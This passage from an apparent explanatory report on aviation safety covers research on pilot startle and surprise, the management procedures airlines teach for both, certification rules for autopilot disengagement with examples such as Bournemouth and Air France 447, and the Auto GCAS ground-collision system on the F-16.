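| Right engine fails after take-off | Yes | 2.8 | 4.0 | 0.46 |
| One flap fails to extend | Yes | 2.6 | 4.2 | 0.33 |
| Cargo slides backwards and the nose pitches up | Yes | 2.6 | 4.1 | 0.33 |
| Bird strike sets off a false stall warning | No | 2.9 | 4.3 | 0.29 |
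| Main flight display goes black | No | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.17 |
| Lightning strike at night | No | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.12 |
| Normal take-off | No | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.13 |
| Normal landing | No | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.09 |

Chen and colleagues then used a statistical model that accounted for differences between scenarios and between pilots. Reaction time was 49 milliseconds longer for each extra point on the startle scale, but only 2 milliseconds longer for each extra point of surprise, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The standard error on the surprise figure was 12 milliseconds, so an effect much larger than about 25 milliseconds per point is unlikely, at least among pilots facing the same event. Neither rating was significantly related to the accuracy of the answers.

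Startle slowed the pilots slightly, but what they had to do with the aircraft mattered more. Going from the bottom of the startle scale to the top would add about 0.2 seconds, while the engine failure added 0.26 seconds compared with a normal take-off, even after the model accounted for startle and surprise. The lightning strike was the most startling event in the experiment, yet on average the pilots were no slower after it than in a normal take-off.

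The direction of causation is also uncertain. The pilots filled in the scales after landing, and those who had struggled with the flight might have remembered the event as more startling because they had struggled.

The surprise result needs equally careful interpretation. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may have been too easy to explain, so the pilots had little reframing to do. An engine failure on a light twin is startling, but any professional pilot already has a frame for it. When the researchers compared whole scenarios instead of individual ratings, the more surprising scenarios did have longer reaction times, with a correlation of 0.72. But there were only eight scenarios, and the surprising ones also tended to be more startling and to require more flying.

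The results do not directly contradict the stall experiment. Landman and colleagues measured whether pilots carried out a recovery properly, and found that surprise made a large difference. Chen and colleagues measured spare mental capacity, which can recover while a pilot still misunderstands the situation. A pilot who firmly holds a mistaken frame may even have plenty of spare capacity, because nothing seems to need explaining.

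The reaction times also show how quickly the pilots recovered. In all six abnormal scenarios, the delay peaked at the first number after the event. It subsided quickly after the lightning strike and the display failure. After the engine failure, the flap failure and the cargo shift, it lasted throughout the 28 seconds measured, probably because the pilots were still busy controlling the aircraft. It lasted similarly long after the false stall warning, perhaps because the noise never stopped.

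Older and more experienced pilots slowed down less. The correlation between flight hours and extra reaction time was about -0.6, but the correlation with age was almost identical, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Experience does not seem to stop pilots feeling startled. In an earlier analysis of 89 airline pilots, Chen found no significant link between flight hours and how startled, surprised or stressed the pilots said they were. Pilots who were generally more anxious reported more stress.

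### When a loud noise improves performance

In *Effects of startle on cognitive performance and physiological activity*, Schwartz, Deniel and Causse (2025) expected startle to impair thinking but found a slight improvement. Their 34 participants, mostly students, did mental arithmetic for 25 minutes. In the easier version, participants compared the result of each sum with 50. In the harder one, they said whether each result matched the one from two sums earlier, so they had to remember and calculate at the same time.

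Nobody had told the participants to expect sounds. They heard six one-second bursts at 95 decibels, either white noise or a metal bar hitting the floor, and four soft beeps for comparison. The researchers scored the first three sums after each sound, combining speed and accuracy. Participants did better after the loud noises than after the beeps in the harder task, but there was no significant difference in the easier one.

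Schwartz and colleagues think the noises caused moderate stress, which made people try harder. Activity in the front of the brain tended to rise after the loud sounds, which fits, although they warn that the brain data had low statistical power. Chen and colleagues offer a compatible explanation for why their own result differed. A student at a desk faces no threat and has only one task, so extra effort can make up for the interruption, while a pilot who is already busy has less effort to spare.

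The design also made strong startle unlikely, because the same two sounds were played three times each. Schwartz and colleagues concede that perhaps only the first was really threatening. About 65% of participants showed visible signs of startle or surprise after at least one sound. Thackray had seen something similar in 1965, when people whose bodies reacted strongly to the first loud noise responded more slowly, but those who reacted strongly to the second responded faster. Arousal may help performance up to a point and then harm it, which would reconcile most of these findings, but none of the experiments shows where that point lies for a pilot.

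### From the simulator to the accident report

Participants in simulator experiments expect something to go wrong. Researchers can mislead them about what and when, but cannot ethically make them believe they are about to die. Sehlström, Ljungberg and colleagues (2022), in *The relation of neuroticism to physiological and behavioral stress responses*, argue that harmless startles rely on the same mechanisms as threatening ones but have weaker effects. If so, the experiments underestimate the effects of a real emergency. Landman tried to compensate by adding distractions, simultaneous failures and time pressure, which make a scenario harder but also less like an ordinary flight.

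Most of these experiments also tested one person at a time, whereas an airliner has a second pilot, who may notice a mistake or may be just as confused. A slower answer to a spoken number doesn't mean that the flight path was worse. It may even reflect good judgement, since Chen and colleagues had told their pilots to ignore the numbers if the aircraft needed attention.

Accident reports use the word "startle" more broadly than laboratory studies do. The BEA, for instance, applied it to both the disturbed flight path of Air France 447 and the pilots' understanding of the situation, but Landman's account would class the second as surprise. Incident databases have the same problem. *Human Factors Associated with Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation* covers 38,655 confidential reports to NASA from 2012 to 2022, of which 6.8% contained words associated with startle or surprise. A keyword search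 like this counts what people wrote, and pilots often use "startle" and "surprise" interchangeably.

The difference matters for training, because relaxation might help a startled pilot, while a surprised one needs practice at making sense of strange situations. It also matters for judging how long a crew will need after a handback. In experiments, the effects of a single startling noise last at most about half a minute. No experiment has found a similar limit for surprise, because a pilot's wrong understanding of the situation lasts until something changes it. That took 80 seconds near Brisbane, and the Loganair crew kept theirs for longer. On Air France 447, the effects of one loud noise should have worn off before the long stall warning began, although other alarms had sounded in the meantime.

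## Can pilots learn to manage startle and surprise?

Pilots cannot learn to switch off the startle reflex, and no syllabus can cover every surprise. Some airlines therefore teach a short procedure to follow afterwards, in which pilots calm themselves and assess the situation before deciding what to do. Masson (2026) explains in *Startle and Surprise Effect Management* that European rules require airlines to address startle and surprise in several parts of pilot training, although the procedure that the European regulator paid to develop is not official guidance.

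Pilots generally like these procedures. The best evidence that they improve decisions is one small simulator experiment, in which the trained pilots also flew worse in the first seconds after the event.

### Unload, Roll, Power as a mental procedure

The Dutch aerospace centre NLR and the airline KLM developed a technique called Unload, Roll, Power, which EASA's *Startle Effect Management* (2018) sets out. The name is confusing because KLM crews already used the same three words to remember how to recover an aircraft from an upset, such as a steep bank. The researchers borrowed them for what they called a "mental upset", expecting pilots to accept familiar terms more readily. In the mental version, the words have nothing to do with the wings or the engines:

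1. **Unload.** The pilot pushes back into the seat to avoid fixating on one instrument, breathes in deeply through the nose and breathes out slowly through the mouth. The pilot then squeezes the upper legs, lets the tension out of the arms and shoulders, and checks on the other pilot with an open question, using their name.
2. **Roll.** One pilot says aloud what they can see, hear, feel and smell, without interpreting it. The other corrects or adds to this, and only then do they work out what it means.
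3. **Power.** The pilots think ahead to what could happen next. They ask whether they are missing information, whether their sources conflict and whether their assumptions are right.

Pilots have long heard advice such as "sit on your hands". The researchers thought doing nothing would feel unnatural to someone whose heart was racing, so they gave pilots something physical to do. They included the colleague's name because people tend to notice their own name even when absorbed in something else.

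For airlines that do not use the words Unload, Roll, Power, the researchers suggested Relax, Observe, Confirm. A later version is Reset, Observe, Confirm. NLR's *Startle & Surprise Effect Management* (2024) describes the reset as communicating, taking physical distance, breathing, relaxing the muscles and checking on their colleague. The pilots then observe before they confirm what is happening. Two of the developers, van Rooij and Boland, write in *Training for Surprises* that the aim is to give pilots skills they can use in any unexpected situation.

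### What the KLM trial measured

Forty-four KLM pilots took part in the trial, although the study's summary says forty. They had an hour and a half of classroom teaching and about an hour in a simulator, where instructors coached them on the technique rather than on solving the problem. Twenty also took a test before any training, in which the pilot flying's main displays went blank during an approach. In the final test, lightning froze the panel used to set the autopilot.

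Instructors had valid observations of 19 pilots in the tests both before and after training. The number who called out what they observed before interpreting it rose from eight to 16, the only improvement that the EASA study reported as statistically significant. The number who checked on their colleague rose from four to 13, but the number who stayed calm fell from 17 to 15.

Pilots can evidently learn the technique in about three hours. But calling out observations was one of the steps they had just learned, so the improvement shows that they followed the training but doesn't show whether it helped them. The researchers stopped most scenarios before the crews had finished deciding what to do, and had no untrained group for comparison. Some of the learning also faded, with the share of pilots who used the breathing technique falling from 71% after the classroom session to 50% at the end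 of the simulator session.

The pilots rated the training 8.3 out of 10, and 39 of the 44 said they would or probably would use the technique. Two months later, 18 pilots answered a follow-up questionnaire. Half of them had been startled or surprised since the training, but only one had used the technique to control the reaction. Seven had used it in other circumstances and found it calming.

The researchers also tried to work out whether the training was worth the money. They estimated that it would cost an airline with 3,000 pilots about 7.4 million euros at first and 720,000 euros a year afterwards. The benefit was much harder to estimate. One method attributed 1% of fatal accidents to startle and surprise, while another linked 66% to them. The researchers then assumed that training would prevent or resolve 35% of startle and surprise events, a figure their trial had not measured.

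### Better decisions, worse flying

Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, added a comparison group. Twenty-four Dutch airline pilots flew a simulated light twin-engined aircraft alone. All of them heard a briefing on startle and surprise, and twelve also learned a procedure called COOL:

- **Calm down.** Take a deep breath, sit upright, relax the shoulders and hands, and notice how much force is going into the controls.
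- **Observe.** Call out the pitch, speed, bank, altitude and vertical speed, along with anything unusual.
- **Outline.** Form a diagnosis, or at least describe how the aircraft is misbehaving.
- **Lead.** Make a plan and carry it out.

After practising, the pilots flew four test scenarios: one flap failing to extend, cargo sliding towards the tail at take-off, a bird strike setting off a false stall warning, and the airspeed display gradually falling below the true speed. The table gives the average share of the researchers' criteria that each group met.

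| What the researchers scored | Example of a criterion | COOL group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate flying | Keep the bank below 40 degrees when the flap fails | 55% | 78% |
| Diagnosis | Recognise that the stall warning is false | 50% | 50% |
| Decisions | Avoid extending the flaps further after one has failed | 60% | 34% |

The differences in flying and in decisions were both statistically significant. The COOL pilots made better decisions even though they understood the problem no better than the other group. For instance, nobody in either group worked out that the cargo had moved, but five of 11 COOL pilots flew the circuit higher to give themselves more room, compared with one of 11 in the other group. COOL seems to have made pilots more cautious about a problem they had not solved, but there is no sign that it helped them with reframing.

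The drawback appeared in the first seconds. When the flap failed, all 12 pilots in the comparison group kept the bank below 40 degrees, but only eight of the 12 COOL pilots did. When the cargo slid back, the researchers had usable recordings of eight COOL pilots whose aircraft pitched up too far. Five of them began calling out readings before lowering the nose, although the researchers had told them all that flying the aircraft came first. One recited the pitch, bank and altitude while the aircraft was still stalling.

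Starting the procedure too early does not explain the whole deficit. In the flap failure, two of the pilots who banked too far had usable recordings, and neither began the Observe step before recovering. Landman and colleagues suggest that the pilots may have been unnaturally focused on trying out the procedure. The groups were also small, so a difference on any one criterion could be partly due to chance.

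COOL did not measurably reduce pilots' anxiety or mental effort either. Those who used it reported slightly more of both than the comparison group, though neither difference was significant. They still typically rated its usefulness at 4 out of 5. A companion paper by Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, *Testing the Applicability of a Checklist-Based Startle Management Method in the Simulator*, reports that some pilots thought it prevented tunnel vision, while others found it too long or said it interfered with thinking. Pilots can evidently approve of a procedure that makes their first responses worse, so their ratings are weak evidence that it works.

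*Easy as ABC* (Piras, Landman and colleagues, 2023) tested a shorter procedure that puts flying first: Aviate, Breathe, Check. It compared 13 pilots who were taught the procedure with 12 who were not. The trained pilots rated ABC's usefulness 7.0 out of 10 in the cargo scenario, compared with 5.2 for COOL in the earlier experiment, but the ratings did not differ significantly in the flap scenario. ABC had no significant effect on stress, mental effort or the pilots' choice of flap setting, the only measure of performance. Because the researchers did not score the pilots' immediate flying, nobody knows whether putting "Aviate" first avoids the drawback seen with COOL.

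### Do pilots use them when it matters?

Every pilot in the COOL group used at least part of the procedure in every test. But they had just practised it, the researchers had asked them to use it, and a note on the control column listed the steps. The results of ordinary airline training were very different.

In *Pilot evaluations of a non-verbal startle and surprise management method* (2019), Landman, Groen and colleagues tried a simpler technique during compulsory simulator training at Luxair. An eight-minute video taught pilots to turn their heads slowly from the side window, across both sets of instruments, to the other pilot. This takes less than ten seconds. The Boeing 737 crews then faced a bomb warning, an explosion and a runaway elevator.

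Few of them used it. Landman and colleagues report 18.4% of 38 Boeing 737 pilots in their abstract, but nine of 38, or 24%, in their results. In a separate Bombardier Q400 session, four of 18 pilots used it. Of the 737 pilots who did not, 37% had forgotten, another 37% thought it did not apply, and the rest used another method. Many pilots saw no point in looking out of the side window. A short video left little time to explain why they should, so the low use may reflect poor teaching as much as a poor technique. Nearly half the 737 pilots had heard about the scenario beforehand, which probably made it less startling.

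The largest body of evidence from real flights is a survey of 239 pilots at a major European airline that introduced its own version of the reset in 2017. *Recovery from startle and surprise* (Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, 2025) reports that 217 of the pilots had been startled or surprised in flight, and 85 of those (39%) had used the method. Most used only part of it. About 70% of the users checked on their colleague or took deep breaths, 40% relaxed their muscles and 22% announced the reset.

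Among the 132 pilots who had not used the reset, the most common reason was not knowing the method. Some were recalling events from before the airline introduced it, so the rate of use among trained pilots may be higher than 39%. But only about 7% of the airline's pilots answered the survey, and instructors were over-represented. Pilots interested in the method may also have been more likely to reply.

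Of the 85 users, 71 called the reset moderately or very useful. Users reported less stress and, to a lesser degree, better awareness and decisions. These reports rely on memories of events that may have happened years earlier, and nobody measured how the pilots flew. About 4% of users reported a negative effect on heart rate, and between 9% and 14% reported one on each of the other aspects in the survey, such as stress and decision-making.

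The second most common reason pilots gave for not using the reset was that they needed to act urgently. Vlaskamp and colleagues call this the "startle paradox": the more a situation startles pilots, the more the method could help them and the harder it is to use. Stress creates an urge to act, but some of these pilots may have been right that they had no time. The survey results cannot show which pilots really had no time.

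In another survey, *Evaluation of Fixed-Wing Pilot Strategies in Startle and Surprise Events*, Ko, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2025) asked pilots whether they would have had time for a ten-second procedure during the event they remembered. Of the 60 who answered, 55% said yes, 20% said maybe and 25% said no. Pilots who had used any technique recalled their stress falling afterwards, and the 12 who had used a breathing technique recalled a larger fall. But stress also fades by itself once the danger passes, and the survey could not separate this from the effect of the technique.

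### The flight path comes first

All these procedures are meant for an aircraft that is already under control. The KLM technique excludes situations in which the flight path is not under control, as in an upset or after a terrain warning, or the pilots themselves are in immediate danger, as in an explosive loss of cabin pressure. At the airline in the 2025 survey, pilots do the reset after protecting themselves and securing the flight path. COOL states the condition only in its instructions, where several pilots overlooked it, while ABC makes control of the aircraft its first step.

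After an autopilot disconnects in smooth, level cruise, a pilot can hold the attitude steady and still spend ten seconds on breathing and looking around. When the autopilot of the ATR 72 at Roselawn handed back control, the ailerons moved almost to their stops within a quarter of a second, so the crew had no safe time for a reset before they had to act. In such a handback, pilots depend on responses they have practised until automatic, and on the state in which the automation leaves the aircraft.

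Air France 447 falls between these cases. The pilot flying had to correct a real bank at once, so a reset in the first few seconds could have made things worse. But 46 seconds passed before the long stall warning began. Once the roll had settled, calling out the pitch and vertical speed might have drawn both pilots' attention to the climb. The monitoring pilot did point out the climb, and the pilot flying kept climbing, so the experiments cannot show whether the callouts would have changed his actions.

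Securing the flight path first also requires the pilot to judge whether it is under control, and a surprised pilot may judge wrongly. The West Air Sweden captain's display showed the nose rising fast when the aircraft was level. For him, trying to secure the flight path would have meant pushing the nose down, which was the fatal mistake. Comparing observations with the co-pilot, whose display was still correct, could have exposed the fault, but these procedures place that step after the flight path is secure. The Asiana 214 crew had no reason to begin a reset while their speed was falling, because they did not yet know anything was wrong.

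## What do certification rules require when an autopilot disengages?

Certification rules limit the state in which an autopilot can leave the aircraft when it disengages, and pilots who suddenly receive control depend on that state. The American rule is section 25.1329, *Flight guidance system*, of the Code of Federal Regulations. The European regulator, EASA, has a rule with nearly the same wording, CS 25.1329. Both cover the autopilot, flight director and autothrust.

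The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) introduced the current version of the rules for new designs and significant changes to existing ones, and Europe followed at the end of 2007. Older types, including the Boeing 737-300 and the A330, had to meet only the rules that applied at the time.

### How large a disturbance the rules allow

The rules limit transients, which are disturbances of the controls or flight path that neither the crew's inputs nor the environment can explain. An example is the lurch that occurs when an autopilot disengages while holding a large control input. A roll caused by a gust or a climb caused by a pilot pulling too hard does not count as a transient.

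The size of the permitted transient depends on the conditions at the time. The examples in the table come from the FAA's advisory circular, which describes one acceptable way to comply but does not bind manufacturers.

| Conditions when the automation disengages | Examples | Largest transient allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing has failed, turbulence is moderate at most, ordinary icing | Minor |
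| Rare normal | Nothing has failed, but the aircraft meets severe turbulence, wind shear, uneven ice or very large freezing drops | Significant |
| Non-normal | A failed engine, lost hydraulics, a large fuel imbalance | Significant |

A minor transient does not significantly reduce safety margins, and the crew can handle it well within their capabilities. It may slightly increase their workload or cause the passengers some discomfort. A significant transient can be much worse. It may cut safety margins significantly and even injure people in the cabin, as long as it does not kill anyone. But staying within the normal flight envelope, or returning to it, must not require:

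- exceptional piloting skill, alertness or strength
- more force on the controls than the general handling rules allow
- accelerations or attitudes that might further endanger people on board, strapped in or not.

The rule gives no figures for bank, pitch or g, so the regulator has to judge what counts as exceptional. Force is easier to measure, but a limit on force is not enough. At Roselawn, the sudden onset of the force probably prevented a timely recovery, even though the force needed was within the regulations. The word "alertness" covers that case better, but alertness is harder to test because a test pilot who knows which failure is coming cannot easily judge how alert an unsuspecting crew would need to be.

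### What the pilots must see and hear

When the autopilot disengages, each pilot must receive a visual and an audible warning, distinct from every other warning in the cockpit. This applies even if a pilot disengaged it on purpose. Under the FAA's guidance, the sound should normally continue until a pilot presses the disconnect button or re-engages the autopilot, but it should not stop the crew from talking to each other.

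The rules require only a caution for loss of autothrust. Regulators use "warning" for alerts that call for immediate action, and "caution" for alerts that call for immediate awareness and action afterwards.

The guidance also addresses autopilots that can stop controlling one axis at a time, as happened on Aeroflot 593. A single switch should engage pitch and roll together. If a manufacturer has a reason to separate them, the cockpit should show the status of each.

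A pilot may also overpower the autopilot without switching it off, for example to avoid another aircraft. The rule forbids the autopilot from creating a hazard when this happens. The FAA would like the autopilot to disengage under any force that clearly shows an intention to overpower it. If a design keeps the autopilot engaged, a long push on the controls or a sudden release of them must not endanger the aircraft, although the manufacturer can rely on an alert and a crew procedure to reduce the danger.

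These provisions appear in the circular's 2016 edition. The FAA has since issued a second change, and its listing for *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2* (2014) shows the circular as active. The second change may include the stricter guidance on overrides that the AAIB sought after the Loganair incident.

### "Bark before bite"

A warning at the moment of disengagement comes too late if the aircraft is about to roll or pitch sharply. The FAA therefore asks for an earlier alert, under the heading "bark before bite", when flying by hand after a disengagement could require exceptional skill or alertness. It tells manufacturers to consider three situations:

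- The autopilot is holding a sustained roll command, perhaps because of uneven ice, fuel or thrust.
- It is holding a sustained pitch command, perhaps because the automatic trim has failed.
- The aircraft has gone beyond the bank or pitch angles that the autopilot would choose to fly.

The alert should give the pilots time to put their hands on the controls and disengage the autopilot themselves. The FAA prefers the autopilot to stay engaged while the aircraft is out of trim. If a manufacturer wants it to disengage automatically when the trim error becomes excessive, the alert must come well before it does. Systems that put an aircraft out of trim on purpose, for instance to help raise the nose for landing, don't need this alert.

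Keeping the autopilot engaged is sensible while it can still control the aircraft, because the crew can use the time to prepare. The alert would have suited China Airlines 006, where the autopilot gradually reached its roll limit as the speed fell. It would probably have been less useful at Roselawn, where simulations showed only a slight tendency to roll until just before the ailerons moved.

### How the FAA changed its mind about autopilots

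Until 2006 the FAA worked from its *Automatic Pilot Systems Approval* (1968), which treated an autopilot as a convenience that reduced the crew's workload but left them responsible for the flight path. Certification therefore concentrated on what a failed autopilot could do to the aircraft, and the FAA expected at least one pilot to monitor the autopilot at all times.

In 1991 an airliner cruising at 31,000 feet rolled into a steep right bank. The crew noticed the bank only when failure lights on the navigation system led them to check their instruments. The aircraft lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached supersonic speed before they recovered. According to the FAA, the investigation showed that an autopilot failure could roll an aircraft so slowly that a crew could barely perceive it.

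In 1994, the year of the Roselawn crash, the FAA set up a Human Factors Team with European regulators and academics to look beyond the label "flightcrew error". The team found that pilots and autopilots could together create hazardous out-of-trim conditions, and that some autopilots could fly at hazardous speeds. The FAA also asked an advisory committee to revise the autopilot rule and align it with Europe's.

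While that work continued, the FAA asked for an early alert in a policy statement, which it proposed in 1999 and finalized in 2001. Its example was gradual icing, which can leave the pilots with an aircraft that is out of trim, close to a stall and flying badly.

One critic argued that the alert would make crews depend more on automation and monitor it less. The FAA answered that alerts add to a crew's vigilance and do not replace it. Other critics pointed out that many faults require the autopilot to disconnect at once, and keeping it engaged just to give notice would make the fault worse. The FAA agreed and exempted sudden faults, so only conditions that persist or build up over time call for an advance alert.

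Icing has remained prominent in the guidance. In 2014 the FAA added large-drop icing, the kind that formed at Roselawn, to its examples of rare normal conditions.

### The upset at Bournemouth

On the night of 23 September 2007, a Thomsonfly Boeing 737-300 with 137 people on board stalled as its crew abandoned an approach to Bournemouth. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the serious incident to Boeing 737-3Q8, registration G-THOF* (2009) shows that the problem began about a minute earlier with the autothrottle, while the autopilot stayed engaged.

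The autothrottle had closed the thrust levers to slow the aircraft, as the crew intended. It disengaged about 20 seconds after the descent towards the runway began, and the levers stayed at idle. The investigators never established why it disengaged. The autopilot held the glide path by raising the nose, and trimmed the tailplane further nose-up as the speed fell. The aircraft was slowing by about a knot per second, the rate the pilots expected at that stage.

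The only alert was a flashing red light with no sound, and neither pilot noticed it. The same light routinely flashes amber for long periods as a 737 slows down on approach, and the AAIB thought crews had probably learned to filter it out. At the investigators' request, airlines searched their flight data and found an autothrottle warning lasting more than nine seconds on 2.5% of 2,354 flights. The investigators called this a first look and not a reliable rate, but it suggests other crews were missing the light too.

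The commander eventually noticed that the speed was 125 knots, ten below the selected speed, and took control. The speed had fallen to 110 knots when the thrust levers began to move forward, and the stall warning activated within 1.5 seconds. He pushed the levers fully forward. A 737's engines hang below its wings, so adding thrust pitches the nose up. Pushing the column forward held the nose down for a few seconds, but then the go-around mode became active, the autopilot disengaged and the nose rose again. Even with the column fully forward, the nose reached 44 degrees above the horizon. The aircraft stalled and slowed to 82 knots before the nose dropped and the crew regained control. They landed safely on their second approach.

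The automatic trim was working and had trimmed the aircraft for low speed and idle thrust. The aircraft became badly out of trim only when the commander applied full power. The FAA's list does not include this kind of out-of-trim problem, and an alert triggered by a sustained pitch command would probably not have sounded. *LOC-I and aircraft trim systems*, a paper by the international pilots' federation IFALPA, distinguishes trim faults from normal trimming followed by a large change in thrust. It gives a slow approach followed by a go-around as a typical example of the second.

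An effective alert when the autothrottle disengaged would have made the problem trivial, because the pilots could have moved the thrust levers by hand. The delay left them with less elevator to push the nose down. Boeing's simulations show that they would have had 6.1 degrees more if the tailplane had been trimmed for the intended approach speed, and another 1.7 degrees if they had used normal go-around thrust instead of the maximum.

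The autothrottle on the same aircraft disengaged again a month later, and the warning stayed on for 31 seconds. The speed fell only to 128 knots this time. The crew applied moderate thrust and trimmed slightly forward, and the nose rose no higher than 8 degrees.

The present rules would also require protection against low speed, because the FAA no longer considers it enough for crews to watch the airspeed. That protection might have come too late here. The FAA considers an alert at about 1.13 times the reference stall speed acceptable. If the landing reference speed of 129 knots was 1.23 times the stall speed, the usual ratio today, the alert would have sounded at about 119 knots, after the commander had noticed the problem.

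The AAIB was concerned that the 737's warning for loss of autothrust, a light with no sound, would have met even the 2007 European rule, which requires only a caution for that failure. It recommended a review. The 2011 version of EASA's general rule on alerts requires a caution to reach the crew through at least two senses, so a light alone should no longer be enough on a new design.

EASA also found that its specifications did not specifically require a means of preventing unusual nose-up trim at low speed. It proposed in *Loss of control or loss of flight path during go-around* (2017) that automatic trim should stop before or at the stall warning, so that a pilot can always lower the nose promptly. EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 21* put the outcome of that work into effect in 2018. At Bournemouth the trim stopped at about the time the stall warning began, so only a limit that acted earlier would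 have made much difference.

### Would Air France 447 have passed?

The A330 did not have to meet the present version of 25.1329, but its autopilot disengagement over the Atlantic would probably have complied. Losing the airspeed data was a non-normal condition, so the rule would have allowed a significant transient. The aircraft itself hardly produced one, since a gust accompanied the first roll and the pilot's inputs caused the steep climb.

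The alarm was also loud and distinctive, and came with a red message. The guidance would not have called for an earlier alert, because the aircraft was in trim and the autopilot disconnected about a second after the probes began to ice up. The FAA exempted this kind of sudden fault in 2001.

Even the flight director bars, whose unprompted return the BEA questioned, behaved much as the FAA's guidance describes. The FAA says the bars should disappear when their guidance is invalid and will typically be visible when the flight director is selected and valid guidance is available.

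The rules limit how much a disengagement may disturb the aircraft, but set no comparable limit on how much understanding the crew may lose. The pilots no longer knew their speed, which displays to trust or how the controls would respond. The ban on requiring "exceptional alertness" does not cover this loss, because it applies to recovery from a transient, and there was hardly any transient.

Section 25.1329 requires designers to minimise "confusion concerning the behavior and operation of the flight guidance system". That requirement could cover the returning bars, but not the airspeed failure that made the autopilot disconnect. A regulator also cannot tell from the word "minimise" how much confusion is too much.

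EASA's rule on alerts, CS 25.1322, partly fills the gap by requiring alerts to give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and decide what to do, even when several alerts appear together. This comes close to covering the criticism by the BEA and the Paris appeal court that no message identified the airspeed failure. A manufacturer could still argue that each message on the A330 correctly named a lost function. EASA's guidance also tells designers to avoid alerts that could increase the danger if a crew misinterprets them. The stall warning that returned when the pilot lowered the nose is a clear example of such an alert.

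Section 25.1302, which covers cockpit equipment generally, comes closest to requiring that the crew be able to understand what is happening. Equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and its design must let the crew intervene appropriately. As far as practicable, it must also help them manage errors that designers can reasonably expect. But the provision on errors excludes lapses of skill in manual flying, and the first hard pull on the sidestick of Air France 447 was arguably such a lapse. Like 25.1329, Section 25.1302 sets no measurable standard for what a crew should understand after a failure.

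Regulators have also tried to prevent Pitot probes from icing up. EASA found that probes had iced up in conditions outside its standard test range. It now advises manufacturers to test them at peak concentrations of ice crystals, about one and a half times the average for a standard cloud. A separate rule requires a caution if the probe heating is off or not working normally. That caution would not have helped the crew of Air France 447, because the ice overwhelmed heaters that were working.

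## When should automation take control instead of handing it back?

Certification rules for autopilots assume that a pilot who hears the alarm can take over, but some systems are built for cases where no one can. A fighter pilot who faints in a tight turn cannot respond to a warning, and neither can an untrained passenger sitting beside an unconscious pilot, so the automation takes control. Engineers have also found ways to keep an ordinary autopilot flying through the kind of failure that disconnected the autopilot on Air France 447.

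### How Auto GCAS keeps a fighter off the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, pulls a fighter up just before it would hit the ground. Lockheed Martin, the US Air Force and NASA developed it for the F-16, and the Air Force began installing it in 2014. It is designed to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft flies into the ground because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious. According to Air Force figures cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

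Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, argued that any further large fall in crashes would require a system that flies the aircraft out of danger and then returns control. Auto GCAS does this in five steps:

1. It predicts the aircraft's path from its position, motion and performance.
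2. It compares that path with a stored map of ground heights.
3. It waits until the predicted path touches the terrain profile.
4. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground.
5. It returns control to the pilot, who can also stop the recovery at any time.

Auto GCAS is designed to act late because F-16 pilots deliberately fly low and dive at targets, and a system that acted early would spoil their attacks. According to Aviation Today (2018), a conscious pilot who knew which way was up would already have reacted by the time the system acts. It can wait this long because it pulls up hard, which lets the aircraft safely get closer to the ground first.

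In 2016, a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness in a high-g manoeuvre. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, reports that the aircraft's automatic recovery system began to act at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The student regained consciousness while the system was pulling up, and pulled too. It took just under 30 seconds to go from loss of control to full recovery.

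Another F-16 pilot, from the Thunderbirds display team, fainted at the start of a dive in April 2018. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes about five seconds of complete incapacitation. He began to move the controls again about one second before the aircraft hit the ground, so no alarm could have given him enough time.

The F-16 also has a button for pilots who realise they are disoriented, which Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* calls the Pilot Activated Recovery System. The button would not help someone like the captain of Flash Airlines 604, who was sure he was banked the other way.

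### Why preventing the crash comes last

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked its three goals, and preventing collisions is the lowest. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which accompanies an open-source version of the software, explains the order:

- **Do no harm.** If the system cannot verify the aircraft's attitude, for example, it switches itself off, because a pull in the wrong direction could cause a crash.
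- **Do not interfere.** It stays out of the way unless a collision is imminent. Pilots turn off systems that keep interrupting them, and a system that is off protects nobody.
- **Avoid ground collisions.** It acts only when the first two conditions are met.

This order suits a system that normally leaves the flying to the pilot. When it is unclear whether Auto GCAS should intervene, it can do nothing and the pilot carries on. An autopilot in cruise does not have that option, because it is already flying the aircraft. If it stops when the right action is unclear, it hands control back to the pilot.

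The latest count is at least 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The figures come from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who announced that Israel was buying the system for its own F-16s. Lockheed Martin gives the same totals on a web page that still refers to June 2019 as a future date, so they may leave out recent saves.

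According to Air Combat Command, testers made 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures before the system entered service. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that it can prevent 98% of these F-16 crashes, and reports that the technology moved to the F-35 in 2019. The F-35 programme office expects it to prevent more than 26 collisions over the life of that fleet.

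The VAIL project goes further and says that the F-16 has had no such crashes since the system was installed. Whether that is true depends on which aircraft and accidents one counts. The Thunderbirds crash happened within that period, and the summary of the accident report does not mention Auto GCAS, so it is unclear whether that aircraft had a working system. The saves are convincing even if the record is not perfect, because several of the pilots would otherwise have died within seconds.

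### Bringing the system to slower aircraft

Small civil aircraft also fly into the ground, but they climb too weakly to rely on a single pull-up. The civil version of the system therefore considers at least three escape maneuvers: straight ahead, climbing left and climbing right. It flies them using an ordinary autopilot, which generally commands less than 2 g.

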